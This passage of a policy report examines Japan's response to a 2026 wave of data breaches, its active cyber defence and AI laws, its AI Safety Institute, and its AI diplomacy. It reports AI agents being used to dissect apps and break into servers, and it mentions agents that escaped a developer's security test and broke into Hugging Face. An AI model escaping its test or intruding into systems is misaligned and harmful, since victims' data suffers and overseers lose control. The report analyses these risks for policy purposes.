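The police can therefore disable attackers' servers more than a year before the government can search internet traffic for them. Until then, the police depend more on victims, security companies and foreign governments to tell them where the servers are.

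### The privacy objection

The main objection to the data powers is that the government copies people's communications before it knows whether they have anything to do with an attack. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and the state has still taken the copies even if it later deletes most of them. A record of which addresses exchanged data, and when, can also show that a journalist was in contact with an official, even if nobody reads their messages.

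The government responds that no person sees unfiltered data, that the filter removes the content of messages, and that an independent body checks both the request and the handling of the data. It also points out that Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia already use foreign-related traffic for national security, under independent supervision.

Members of the lower house amended the bill. They added a clause that forbids unduly restricting the secrecy of communications and specified what the commission must report to parliament. They also required the government to review the scheme about three years after the data powers begin.

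The answer is fairly convincing on content, because the law limits what the filter may keep, but less convincing on scale. Five commissioners will have to judge technical claims about traffic that they cannot easily check, and under the law they are expected to approve a justified request without delay. The first useful evidence will be how often they refuse, which cannot be known before late 2027.

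### The breaches of autumn 2026

The number of breaches rose sharply only a few days after the reporting duties took effect. A different body, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published the figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The commission is Japan's privacy regulator, and companies must report leaks of personal data to it.

Reports of leaks through unauthorised access rose from 166 in April to 303 in September, then reached 830 in the first 16 days of October. That was about 52 a day, compared with ten in September. The total since April was 2,094, more than the 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year, as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) noted.

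Most of the 830 leaks in October were fairly small, with 588 affecting no more than 100,000 people each. Eighteen affected between one million and ten million people, and four affected more than ten million. In 197 cases the company did not yet know how many people were affected. The regulator put the total since April at about 260 million people. That is roughly twice Japan's population because the regulator counted each person once for every leak that included them.

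The number of reports is also higher than the number of attacks. A company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same incident, and one attack on a cloud provider can prompt reports from many of its customers. The figures also leave out government agencies and industries that report through other authorities, including finance and telecoms. Duplicate reports and omissions make the true total uncertain, but they can't easily explain a fivefold rise in the daily rate within weeks, unless a few attacks on shared suppliers produced a large share of the new reports.

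On 28 October, Sony Life Insurance, the discount chain Don Quijote, the games publisher Bandai Namco Entertainment and Kyushu University reported possible leaks, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). All Nippon Airways, the restaurant company Matsuya Foods and Ryohin Keikaku, which runs the Muji shops, did the same two days later. Ryohin Keikaku later said about 27.26 million records were at risk.

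### What is known about AI's part

The National Cybersecurity Office described the attackers' usual method in a 26 October paper, summarised in ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Attackers searched Japanese websites and apps exhaustively for a way in. After breaking into a web server, they looked for its databases and stole personal information within a fairly short time. The Office thought they were probably using AI to examine targets and break in, and expected more similar attacks.

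Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology warned on 13 October that attackers were downloading Android apps from the Japanese section of Google's app store and taking them apart to find the address of each company's server and the format of the requests the app sends. The attackers used this information to plan a separate attack on each server. Sometimes they only had to change the customer number in a request for a badly designed server to return another customer's data. A person can do all of this without AI, but analysing hundreds of apps takes a long time, and an AI agent can do that kind of work at low cost.

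The Office repeated its judgement about AI on 5 November in a warning to businesses, described in 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026). It added that attackers might in some cases have used AI to combine several weaknesses that security checks had rated as minor. However, it named only ordinary causes: insecure apps, badly configured websites, and software that was out of date or no longer supported. The Office did not say how many cases each cause accounted for or how many attacks used AI.

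By 25 October JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer security incidents in Japan, had added attacks that misused an AI penetration-testing tool to its warnings, according to a headline listed by 春夏冬. Britain's NCSC described attacks with similar tools a month later. AI therefore probably played a part in some of the Japanese attacks, but nobody has published how many of the 830 reports involved it. The increase in speed and volume is consistent with the use of AI, but one active group with a good conventional tool could have caused part of it.

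The uncertainty makes little practical difference to the companies at first, because closing an exposed administration page stops both AI agents and human intruders. It matters more for Takaichi's diplomacy. If AI caused most of the rise, Japan has a strong interest in what foreign developers release and to whom, whereas it can largely fix the problem domestically if the main cause was neglected software.

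### The ministerial meetings of 26 October and 6 November

The government first issued warnings. On 6 October Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for cyber security, asked the public to guard against misuse of leaked data, and two days later officials asked ministries to pass information about incidents to the National Cybersecurity Office. Businesses also asked for help. The government's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) handled 309 enquiries at its cybersecurity desk from July to September, up from 162 a year earlier, according to 春夏冬.

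On 20 October a policy group in Takaichi's party called the situation the eve of a cyber emergency. It noted that intruders were hitting many companies that hold large amounts of data but are outside the infrastructure sectors covered by the stricter rules. It proposed a new response headquarters under the prime minister. Takaichi did not adopt that proposal at the two ministerial meetings that followed, at least in her published remarks, but she acted on the group's point about companies outside those sectors.

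On 26 October, Takaichi told each minister to quickly collect information from victims in the industries they oversee, including those not classed as infrastructure, and send it to the National Cybersecurity Office. She wanted more security companies to join the council where government and industry share information. Victims should get the help they needed wherever they first asked, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

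Takaichi also brought forward two uses of AI in cyber defence. Ministries would use high-performance AI to check their own systems for vulnerabilities, drawing on the expertise of Japan's AISI. IPA would have highly skilled specialists use AI to simulate attacks and fix the flaws they found. She said that once the government understood an attack, it would choose from every available response to the attackers, including disabling servers.

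The emergency package followed on 6 November, three days before Takaichi joined Macron's meeting. It has four pillars, as the Prime Minister's Office of Japan records:

- basic security measures, with the help of AI
- stronger collection of information, investigation and analysis
- a strategic response to attacks
- more support for victims and measures to limit the damage

The cabinet released about 10 billion yen from its reserves the same morning. The police received 4.1 billion yen, mostly for equipment and software, and the Digital Agency received 3.8 billion for securing its own systems. Another 2 billion went to AI-assisted checks of important government systems. The money covered only immediate needs, and Takaichi asked ministers to work out how to pay for the rest. At midday on 7 November, 日本時事新聞 could not find the text of the package on the government's websites, so the public knew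 its headings and first payments but not its timetable or full cost.

Takaichi also instructed Furukawa to consider amending the 2025 law to improve Japan's ability to detect attacks, and to study how the National Cybersecurity Office could identify and analyse suspicious traffic to private companies as well as government bodies. He was to use other leading countries' systems as examples. She wanted infrastructure operators to report attacks within a few hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest.

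The review comes very early, since the data powers have not yet started and the law had set its own review for about three years after they do. The fivefold rise in breaches is a good reason to hurry. However, wider monitoring of company traffic would revive the privacy objection before anyone has seen whether the existing safeguards work. Takaichi did not say whether companies would have to consent, which largely determines how serious that objection is.

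### An attack on a power company

Security staff at a large electricity company might find an intruder on a computer that helps control the grid.

The company must now report to the industry ministry, which oversees electricity, and to the prime minister, and the National Cybersecurity Office brings the information together. The current order tells the company to report "promptly" and to include only what it knows so far, but doesn't specify a number of hours. One company might report within hours while another waits days for its lawyers to review the report, and both could argue that they had been prompt.

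| | Present rules | Takaichi's aims of 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| First report | "Promptly", with the facts known so far | Within hours if possible, otherwise by the end of Tuesday |
| Fuller report | Within 30 days of discovery | No change announced |
| Suspicious traffic to the company | The company has to notice it | The Office might also detect it |

Once the Office has the report, it can warn other power companies that use the same equipment and tell the manufacturer about the flaw. The responsible ministry can then ask the manufacturer to act. Starting these steps sooner is the main benefit of a faster report, because an attacker with an AI agent can try the same method on several companies in one day. In the British AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the quickest takeover of a simulated network took 5 hours 18 minutes. If an attack on a second company began when the first company discovered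 its intruder, and moved at that speed, it could be over by half past three that afternoon. A report at noon might prevent it, but one at eleven that night would come too late, even though it would meet the same-day target.

日本時事新聞 argued that the government's order should set a reporting deadline in hours. Companies would not have to finish their investigation by then, since the first report covers only known facts. But staff have to write to two authorities while still trying to remove the intruder, so the form would need to be very short.

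If the intruder also stole customers' data, the company would have to file a separate report with the privacy regulator within three to five days. If the intruder had broken into only the company's customer website, the 2025 law would probably not require a report, because that website doesn't control the electricity supply.

Next, the government looks for the server controlling the attack. If it is in Japan, designated police can order its administrator to disconnect it, or disable it themselves with the commission's approval. If it appears to be abroad, only officers of the National Police Agency may act, and they must consult the foreign minister first. The prime minister could also bring in the military if a highly organised group abroad was responsible and the police needed the military's skills.

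### Developments since the package

On 13 November attackers broke into KARTE, a service of the Japanese company Plaid, and the resulting leaks affected about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). Jiji also reported that a survey by MM Research Institute counted 237 breaches in November. Of these, 52 were at providers of cloud services for businesses, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. The institute uses its own count, so its total can't be compared with the privacy regulator's.

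On 5 November, eight days before the attack on KARTE, the National Cybersecurity Office warned about contractors. Its 23 example measures included extra login checks for contractors and contracts that require them to report incidents. Companies can't make changes like these in a week. A rating scheme that would let them compare suppliers' security will not open for applications until March 2027.

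The KARTE case also shows a gap in the reporting requirements. Customer analysis and email distribution are not among the 15 sectors with designated operators, so a supplier of these services would normally have no duty to report an intrusion to the National Cybersecurity Office, even when thousands of companies rely on it. Takaichi's instruction to collect information from every industry could help, but only if victims are willing to talk to their ministry.

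Also on 13 November, Japanese Communist Party members of parliament asked the government and the privacy regulator to put the protection of personal data before its use, according to 日本時事新聞's *共産党、「AI攻撃」で個人情報の保護優先を要求 マイナンバー制度の見直しなど5項目* (2026). They called for stricter rules for companies and a review of the national identity number system, including its possible abolition. Companies that store less data have less to lose in an attack. The party was concerned about data that companies and the state already hold, whereas the objection to the 2025 law is about data that the state will collect.

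### What Japan cannot do alone

Japan can shorten its reporting deadlines and patch its own systems alone, but it needs other countries' help to act against the attackers. In 2024, 99.4 per cent of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed came from foreign IP addresses.

Identifying the attacker therefore depends on records that foreign companies and authorities hold. On 26 October Takaichi told Furukawa to work on this with allies, like-minded countries and foreign agencies. The 2025 law also allows the government to share its own analysis with foreign governments, which makes it easier to ask for theirs in return.

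Disabling a server abroad is legally harder than finding it, because entering it without permission may violate the other country's sovereignty. The Japanese government says it would stay within international law, relying on the principle of necessity if it had to. That principle allows a state to take an otherwise unlawful step if the step is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.

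The "only way" condition is hard to meet. If the server is in a friendly country whose police could disconnect it within an hour, Japan would struggle to claim it had no alternative. The claim is stronger where local authorities refuse to help or do not answer, but an intrusion by Japanese police or soldiers is then more likely to cause a diplomatic dispute. Good contacts abroad therefore reduce how often Japan would need its most controversial power.

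Takaichi's second danger, loss of control, would test these arrangements differently. The intruder at the power company might be an AI agent that had escaped from a foreign developer's security test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Japanese police might trace the agent to a rented server and disable that server. The developer could explain what the agent was doing and shut down any other copies, but the 2025 law would not require it to warn anyone in Tokyo, because the law's duty to report applies to infrastructure operators in Japan.

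## Japan's AI law and AI Basic Plan

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, the same month as the active cyber defence law. The AI law obliges companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for refusing. Takaichi took office five months later and has built on the law with two national plans and more money for Japan's AISI.

### What the law requires

The law's main purpose is to promote AI. Lawmakers described AI as a fundamental technology for the economy and wanted Japan to keep the ability to develop it (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). Under one of the law's basic principles, AI should be developed and used transparently because improper use could help criminals, leak personal information or infringe copyright. The law does not define frontier models or require any test before a model's release.

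Under the law, companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business "must cooperate" with government measures, but need only "endeavor" to adopt AI. The law contains no fines or other penalties, so a company that fails to cooperate risks little more than its reputation and its relations with officials.

The government must study AI trends at home and abroad and analyse cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights. It then gives guidance and advice. If an app produced fake intimate images of real people, for example, officials could examine the case, advise the maker to add filters and warn other companies. If the maker ignored the advice, officials would have to use other laws, because the AI law gives them no power to search the maker's offices, demand its records or ban the app.

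The law also created the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every cabinet minister. It drafts the AI Basic Plan and coordinates the ministries. It can request documents and explanations from public bodies and, where particularly necessary, ask anyone else for cooperation, though a foreign developer could decline.

Japan does use penalties for narrower problems. A 2026 amendment to its privacy law lets companies share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. The amendment also introduced penalties for breaking these conditions.

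### The first plan and its revision

The cabinet adopted Japan's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) on 23 December 2025. The government aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It admitted that people in Japan did not yet use AI much in daily life or work, and that investment lagged behind even some smaller economies. The plan listed cyberattacks among the risks, along with discrimination, disinformation and false output.

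The government had expected to revise the plan about once a year, but it published a draft revision, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), after six months, on 19 June 2026. The cabinet adopted the final version on 14 July. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) linked the early revision to rapid innovation, including the launch of Claude Mythos.

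The second plan is still mostly about getting organisations to use AI, especially agents. The government added a fourth principle, which encourages people to try things first and learn from their mistakes.

The section on cyberattacks changed much more. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes agents that find a system's vulnerabilities, then plan an attack, carry it out and revise it as they go. The plan builds on Project YATA-Shield and commits the government to checking important government systems with frontier models. Japan's AISI is to evaluate how good AI models are at hacking and defence. Twelve ministries and agencies, led by the Cabinet Secretariat, share this work. The emergency package of 6 November therefore sped up some work that the cabinet had already approved in July.

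The government promises to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers on cybersecurity. It also wants Japan's AISI to collect and share information about vulnerabilities and incidents in other countries. The plan names no developer and sets no date for an agreement, so these promises depend on what officials can negotiate.

Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft also strengthened measures against disinformation, including support for technology that detects AI-generated content. The December plan already contained a commitment to that support in nearly the same words, so the revision added little on this subject.

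The second plan does not mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a warning about "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions", such as one faulty agent passing bad instructions to others. The government also wants developers to build control functions into their models. These measures could help with loss of control, but that is a different problem from malfunction, since OpenAI's agents were working very effectively when they broke into Hugging Face.

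Timing probably explains the omission. The French foreign minister said that attack ended on 13 July, the day before the cabinet adopted the plan, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents later. Takaichi went further than her government's main AI policy document by naming loss of control on 9 November.

### Japan's AI Safety Institute

The AI law does not mention Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024. The institute is part of IPA, the government's information-technology agency, and its work involves 12 ministries and five research and technical bodies, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). It has no regulatory powers and does not issue fines or approvals, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. A developer can therefore release a model in Japan without showing it to the institute.

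On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, officials presented a Cabinet Office paper on how to strengthen the institute. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) concluded that the institute lacked the resources to build its own testing tools or evaluate models itself. It had mainly produced guides for companies, for example on red-teaming, and had paid companies such as NEC to develop a tool that automatically checks whether a model gives harmful answers. It had not looked for backdoors, which are hidden features that make a model misbehave when someone triggers them.

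The institute had 31 staff at the time, including people who also worked elsewhere, while its British counterpart had about 200 in September 2025. In December 2025 Takaichi had told ministers to aim for 200. The Cabinet Office's roadmap provides for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, which is half her target.

Funding is less of a problem for the institute than it was. The government's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 included 8.8 billion yen to strengthen it, compared with 380 million yen a year earlier. But a supplementary budget is better suited to buying computers than to paying long-term salaries. Takaichi's party wanted stable annual funding and salaries above civil service levels, which would help the institute compete with AI companies for staff. Ministries were also preparing to lend it 13 officials, but only for a year or two each.

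The Cabinet Office wants the institute to start testing whether people could misuse frontier models to cause serious harm, for example by making chemical or biological weapons. The institute would begin with new products from companies that have signed agreements with it. Officials planned to build the testing facilities before carrying out the evaluations, so Japan will depend on foreign evaluators' results for some time.

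Anthropic signed an agreement with Japan's AI Safety Institute on 29 October 2025, eight days after Takaichi became prime minister. They agreed to share information about evaluation, develop tests together and discuss future technology. The Cabinet Office's summary of the agreement does not mention access to models before release, which American testers have under their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's institute also has privileged access to leading models, according to the same paper.

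Japan's AISI also belongs to the international network of government testers and has led the network's work on joint testing. The network's ten members include the American, British and French bodies. Membership lets Japan learn from better-equipped institutes, though those institutes may have promised developers to keep their most useful findings confidential.

### Japan's rules and the Paris Call

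Japan did not sign the Paris Call, but its domestic policy already covers part of what the signatories promised.

| | Promise in the Paris Call | Closest Japanese equivalent | Missing in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Developers support outside testing "where appropriate" | Voluntary guides and cooperation with Japan's AISI | A duty to allow tests, and an institute able to run them fully |
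| Incident reporting | Signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents | Infrastructure operators must report cyber intrusions | A duty for AI developers to report |
| Halting a model | Developers maintain mechanisms that can shut a model down | Police may disable a server used in a cyberattack | A duty for developers to have such mechanisms, and a power to order their use |

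Neither Japan's AI law nor the Paris Call lets an evaluator insist on access. The larger difference is practical, because Britain's AISI can do a great deal with the access developers grant it, while Japan's cannot yet. The promise of strict compliance with safety standards would fit Japan less well, since companies are free to ignore its guidelines.

Japan has more to build on in incident reporting. In May, *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), by the institute's chief researcher, presented a system for extending ordinary cybersecurity incident response to AI. The Cabinet Office's April paper proposed that government and companies prepare together for serious international incidents. It named the National Cybersecurity Office for the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies. If this works, a developer whose agent has entered a Japanese hospital's network would know whom to call in Tokyo,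 though it would not be required to call.

Japan has no real equivalent to the shutdown promise. Disabling a server can stop one attack, but the same model may be running on thousands of other machines. The government can at least stop using a model in its own work. About 180,000 officials have access to GENAI, the government's own AI system, which is meant to avoid relying heavily on any one supplier or model. Switching models would protect ministries but would not affect anyone else using the old one.

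The April paper shows that officials have considered going further. They wanted the institute to advise on policies to prevent the development and distribution of AI with a high potential for misuse or serious malfunction, and to give technical information to those able to keep dangerous products off the market. The paper does not say who would have the authority to act on this advice, and the AI law does not give anyone that authority.

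Japan could therefore endorse shared testing methods and voluntary alerts abroad without changing its law. Endorsing compulsory testing or an official power to halt a model would be harder, since Japan has neither.

### The case for a light approach

Investment is the government's most obvious reason for caution, because Japan already trails in AI and the government doesn't want to give developers and their customers another reason to go elsewhere. There is no good evidence yet that the law has helped. In its second plan, the government found that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. But the law was only about six months old at the end of that year, so the figures don't show that it failed.

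The argument about speed has better support. The cabinet adopted the revised plan 25 days after publishing the draft, whereas a change to the law would have needed to go through parliament. The European Union wrote detailed obligations into its AI Act, and in November 2025 the European Commission announced a 16-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems. Guidelines are also easier to adapt. If lawmakers had tried to list dangerous AI abilities in May 2025, they could easily have missed the hacking skills that alarmed Japanese banks a year later.

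But companies don't have to follow the plan, so the ability to change it quickly matters less. Although the cabinet can redirect ministries and spending in a few weeks, it cannot use the plan to make a developer delay a release.

### The case against it

The main weakness is that Japan cannot compel the foreign developers whose models worry it most. On 22 May the Japanese government, like the banks, was waiting for Mythos, and officials expected American plans to give it access within two weeks, according to The Nation's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026).

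Stricter rules would solve only part of this problem. Japan could require outside testing before a company sells a model there. That would not cover a model not yet released, as Mythos was, or an in-house test in California. A developer might also respond by releasing its models later in Japan, leaving Japanese defenders with weaker tools than foreign attackers.

A reporting duty would be easier to justify. Japan could require developers that sell models there to tell the National Cybersecurity Office when one of their agents enters a Japanese system without permission, even if the agent escaped from a test abroad. This would add little work for careful developers, and a fine would give Japan some leverage over developers that do business there.

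In July, Takaichi announced a review of the AI law that could lead to such a change, though the second plan does not mention penalties in connection with the review. In April, the Cabinet Office had proposed that the institute help draft voluntary guidance, and binding law where regulation proved necessary.

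## Japan's international AI diplomacy

Because Japan cannot compel foreign developers, it has tried to persuade them through international agreements. Its main effort, the Hiroshima AI Process, began before the AI summits and is voluntary. Takaichi has added high-level AI talks with France and Germany, a plan to host a summit, and a digital component to Japan's Indo-Pacific policy.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

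G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in the city in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. That December, their digital ministers adopted guiding principles and a code of conduct, which the leaders then endorsed. The principles apply to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code is more detailed and lists 11 actions for developers only, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. These include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems, helping people recognise AI-generated content and working on technical standards.

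The code already covers much of what Takaichi warned about in November 2026. It tells developers to look for risks that include offensive cyber abilities and models that copy themselves. The G7 had therefore agreed three years earlier that such risks deserved attention, but it had no way of knowing whether developers were acting on them.

In May 2024 Japan launched the Friends Group, made up of countries and regions that endorse the spirit of the process. By January 2026 it had 57 countries and one region as members, many more than the G7. Governments can join without passing a law or opening a testing institute, which helps explain the group's size. A separate Partners Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps members put the process into practice.

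### How a company files a report

At the G7's request, the OECD wrote a questionnaire on how organisations apply the code and launched it in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Some needed an explanation, such as how a company tests whether a model is ready to move beyond development. Others needed only a yes or no, such as whether the company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks (OECD, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*).

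To file a report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that follows the OECD's recommendation on AI. It answers every question and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check three things: that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. The OECD publishes the report in full, and the organisation must file again within a year.

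Nobody checks whether the answers are true. Suppose a developer reports that it isolates its agents from the internet before testing their hacking skills. The OECD's staff would check that the link to the developer's safety policy opens, but they would not ask for test records or visit the laboratory, so they would not know if the agents had in fact been online.

The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information or acting differently from what it reported. It can also ask for supporting information that it does not publish. These powers could deter an outright lie, but they depend on someone else discovering it, most likely a journalist, a rival or an employee.

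### Who has filed

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Japanese organisations, including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank, filed nine of the 2025 reports, more than those of any other country. American filers that year included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. No French organisation filed in 2025, but ten did in 2026, including the Paris public transport operator RATP. France held the G7 presidency that year and hosted the launch of a new version.

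At least 15 of the 25 organizations that filed in the first year did so again in 2026. Two prominent Japanese companies, SoftBank and the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks, did not, although both had promised in May to complete the new questionnaire (OECD, 2026). They last filed in April 2025, so the OECD's rules already allow it to remove them from the scheme, which Japan started.

Four of the ten companies on the Canadian list of Paris Call signatories filed reports in 2026: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI had promised a report but had not filed one by the end of November. Sakana AI, another signatory, had neither promised nor filed one. No Chinese developer has taken part, and China does not belong to any of the groups whose members' companies may file.

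The first reports were not very informative. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of them, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Companies described their red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some large developers mainly linked to their own policy documents and were vague about how they applied them. Part of the problem was that the questionnaire included questions companies could answer with a simple yes, such as whether they had a privacy policy.

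The OECD released version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Its questions are more structured and differ for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI systems. It also covers agents and lets companies describe when their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But a company can still complete the report without naming the risks it faces or explaining which safeguard deals with which risk, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?*, a study of 200 of the world's largest listed companies.

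The omission matters for loss of control. In the public documents that Saeri and colleagues examined, 85 per cent of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed, so the figures do not describe the whole industry. Still, they suggest that many developers will avoid discussing misalignment if a form lets them.

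### Expanding the process in 2026

On 19 February, Takaichi told the New Delhi AI summit by video that Japan would host a ministerial meeting of the Friends Group (Jiji Press, *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*, 2026). The group met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. In her message to the meeting, Takaichi called AI a cornerstone of Japan's growth strategy (Takaichi, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

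The members announced an action plan for the following year, and it is also voluntary. The OECD, Japan and Thailand are to lead workshops on the reporting scheme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies are to share knowledge with governments through seminars and websites, according to *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Japan, Singapore and the Korean school are also to study how the reporting scheme could work with countries' own rules. This may be the most useful part of the plan. If several governments accepted the same report as evidence under their own rules, companies would save time and have a stronger reason to file. But those governments would need to know that the report was accurate.

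### Talks with France

Takaichi and Macron issued two statements in Tokyo on 1 April 2026, one general and one on AI. The three parts of the AI statement cover the safety of AI, its use for security, and helping other countries develop it. The two leaders agreed to set up a high-level dialogue on AI. They also welcomed an agreement between Sakana AI and Current AI, a French organisation, and asked companies to cooperate on a wider range of models, especially multilingual ones, according to the Japanese foreign ministry (外務省).

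In the general statement, the leaders said they wanted to work together through the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France began in 2024, to address the unregulated spread of commercial hacking tools (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Déclaration conjointe*, 2026). This part of the two statements relates most closely to the following autumn's attacks, which used adapted intrusion-testing tools. However, the process deals with people who make, sell and use such tools, and would not prevent an agent from escaping during a developer's own test.

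The Japan-France AI dialogue first met in Paris on 19 June. According to *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, officials discussed military and other security uses of AI, work with developing countries, preparations for a summit in Japan, and how each country could keep running AI without relying on others. Before the April summit, fnnews, citing Nikkei, had reported that the cooperation aimed to reduce dependence on China. Japan's wait for access to Claude Mythos that spring also gave it reason to worry about depending on American suppliers.

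On 19 October, Japan and France held their first cyber consultation in about three years. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日仏サイバー協議、約3年ぶりに東京で開催 4月の首脳声明受け8回目*, the Japanese side included the National Cybersecurity Office and the police, and the French side included the national cybersecurity agency. The two sides compared strategies and discussed training for countries with weaker defences. The Japanese foreign ministry announced no specific agreement and did not say whether the talks covered commercial hacking tools.

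Japanese and French communications officials met in Tokyo on 5 November, four days before Macron's meeting on AI and security. One of the subjects, described as "AI" at their previous session in December 2024, was now "AI security". The Japanese officials explained progress in the Hiroshima process, and the French officials described their work on reliable AI and the results of the G7 ministers' meetings. The two sides made no new agreement, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). The published account does not mention the Paris Call, although France was about to publish it.

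| Talks in 2026 | What the two sides agreed | What they only discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of Japan and France, 1 April | To start a high-level AI dialogue and cooperate on Japan's summit | The need for closer work on the safety and security risks of AI models |
| Japan-France AI dialogue, 19 June | To continue the dialogue | National AI capabilities, security uses, developing countries and the summit |
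| Japan-France cyber consultation, 19 October | To continue the consultations | Cyber strategies and training for other countries |
| Leaders of Japan and Germany, 28 October | To start a high-level AI dialogue and coordinate on the summit | No further details on AI reported |
| Japan-France communications talks, 5 November | Nothing new; next session planned for 2027 | AI security, mobile networks, quantum technology and protection of minors |

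Some of these talks were useful even though they produced few agreements, because officials who already know each other can arrange help against foreign attackers faster. But by November, seven months after the leaders' statements, the French and Japanese governments had announced no joint test, shared alert procedure or common standard.

### Germany and other partners

Takaichi announced the German dialogue after meeting Chancellor Friedrich Merz in Tokyo on 28 October. News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework* gives no date for the dialogue's first session and no list of subjects. Germany is a useful partner, particularly for the summit, because it is a G7 member that, like Japan, has not signed the Paris Call. The two countries' communications officials had already discussed AI in Berlin in September.

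Japan's work in Asia mostly aims to help other countries use AI. It launched an AI initiative with ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, on 26 October 2025, five days after Takaichi took office. In March 2026 it invited AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries, including Indonesia and Vietnam, for a week-long visit. It also holds workshops with the OECD to help governments in the region write AI policies, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Diplomacy*. The ministry combines this work with promoting Japanese AI businesses abroad, so the same programme can spread safety practices and find customers for those businesses.

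Japan and India held their first AI strategic dialogue in Mumbai and Bengaluru on 21 and 22 April 2026. They also want to bring 500 highly skilled Indian AI professionals to Japan by 2030, according to The Tribune.

The foreign ministry's overview of AI diplomacy does not list similar AI dialogues with the United States or Britain. Much of the contact with Washington on AI security goes through other channels, such as the US Treasury's talks with Japanese banks about Mythos. On 13 October 2026, Japan's cyber ambassador attended two meetings in Singapore, one with the United States, Australia and India and the other with the United States and the Philippines. Japan's main documented links with Britain are through shared groups, including the G7 and the network of government testing bodies.

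### The summit Takaichi wants to host

Takaichi had announced the plan by 1 April 2026, when Macron agreed to cooperate closely on it. India welcomed it in July, and Germany agreed to help in October. Japan has still not published a date or a theme. The French version of the April statement gives the timing as "dès que possible" (as soon as possible), and Takaichi was no more precise in later remarks.

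Takaichi's speech of 10 July is the best indication of the summit's theme. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, she told the minister in charge, Kimi Onoda, to arrange the summit because Japan had to work with the rest of the world to transform society through "trustworthy AI". That suggests the summit would focus on how to adopt AI widely while managing its risks. It would be broader than the Bletchley summit and would probably give companies' products more prominence, as the Paris summit did in 2025.

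Japan's official English summary of the April meeting refers to "the AI Summit", as if Japan were to host the next event in the existing series. But that series already has hosts for 2027 and 2028, so the earliest Japan could host is 2029, which is hard to reconcile with "as soon as possible".

Japan could instead hold a smaller meeting in the interval between two of the main summits. The Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain held six months after Bletchley, is a partial precedent, although it was part of the main series. Japan could also turn the next Friends Group meeting, which it will host in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027, into something close to a summit by inviting heads of government and company leaders. However, February is very soon for that, and Japan has not announced any such plan.

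A separate summit would let Japan choose the guests and the text, but it would add to a crowded calendar, with the Geneva summit and Britain's G20 work on AI standards due in 2027. The few government officials who understand frontier models would have to prepare for all of these events. Japan would have a better case for another summit if it offered something the others lacked, such as agreed rules for warning a foreign government about an escaped agent.

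### AI in the Indo-Pacific policy

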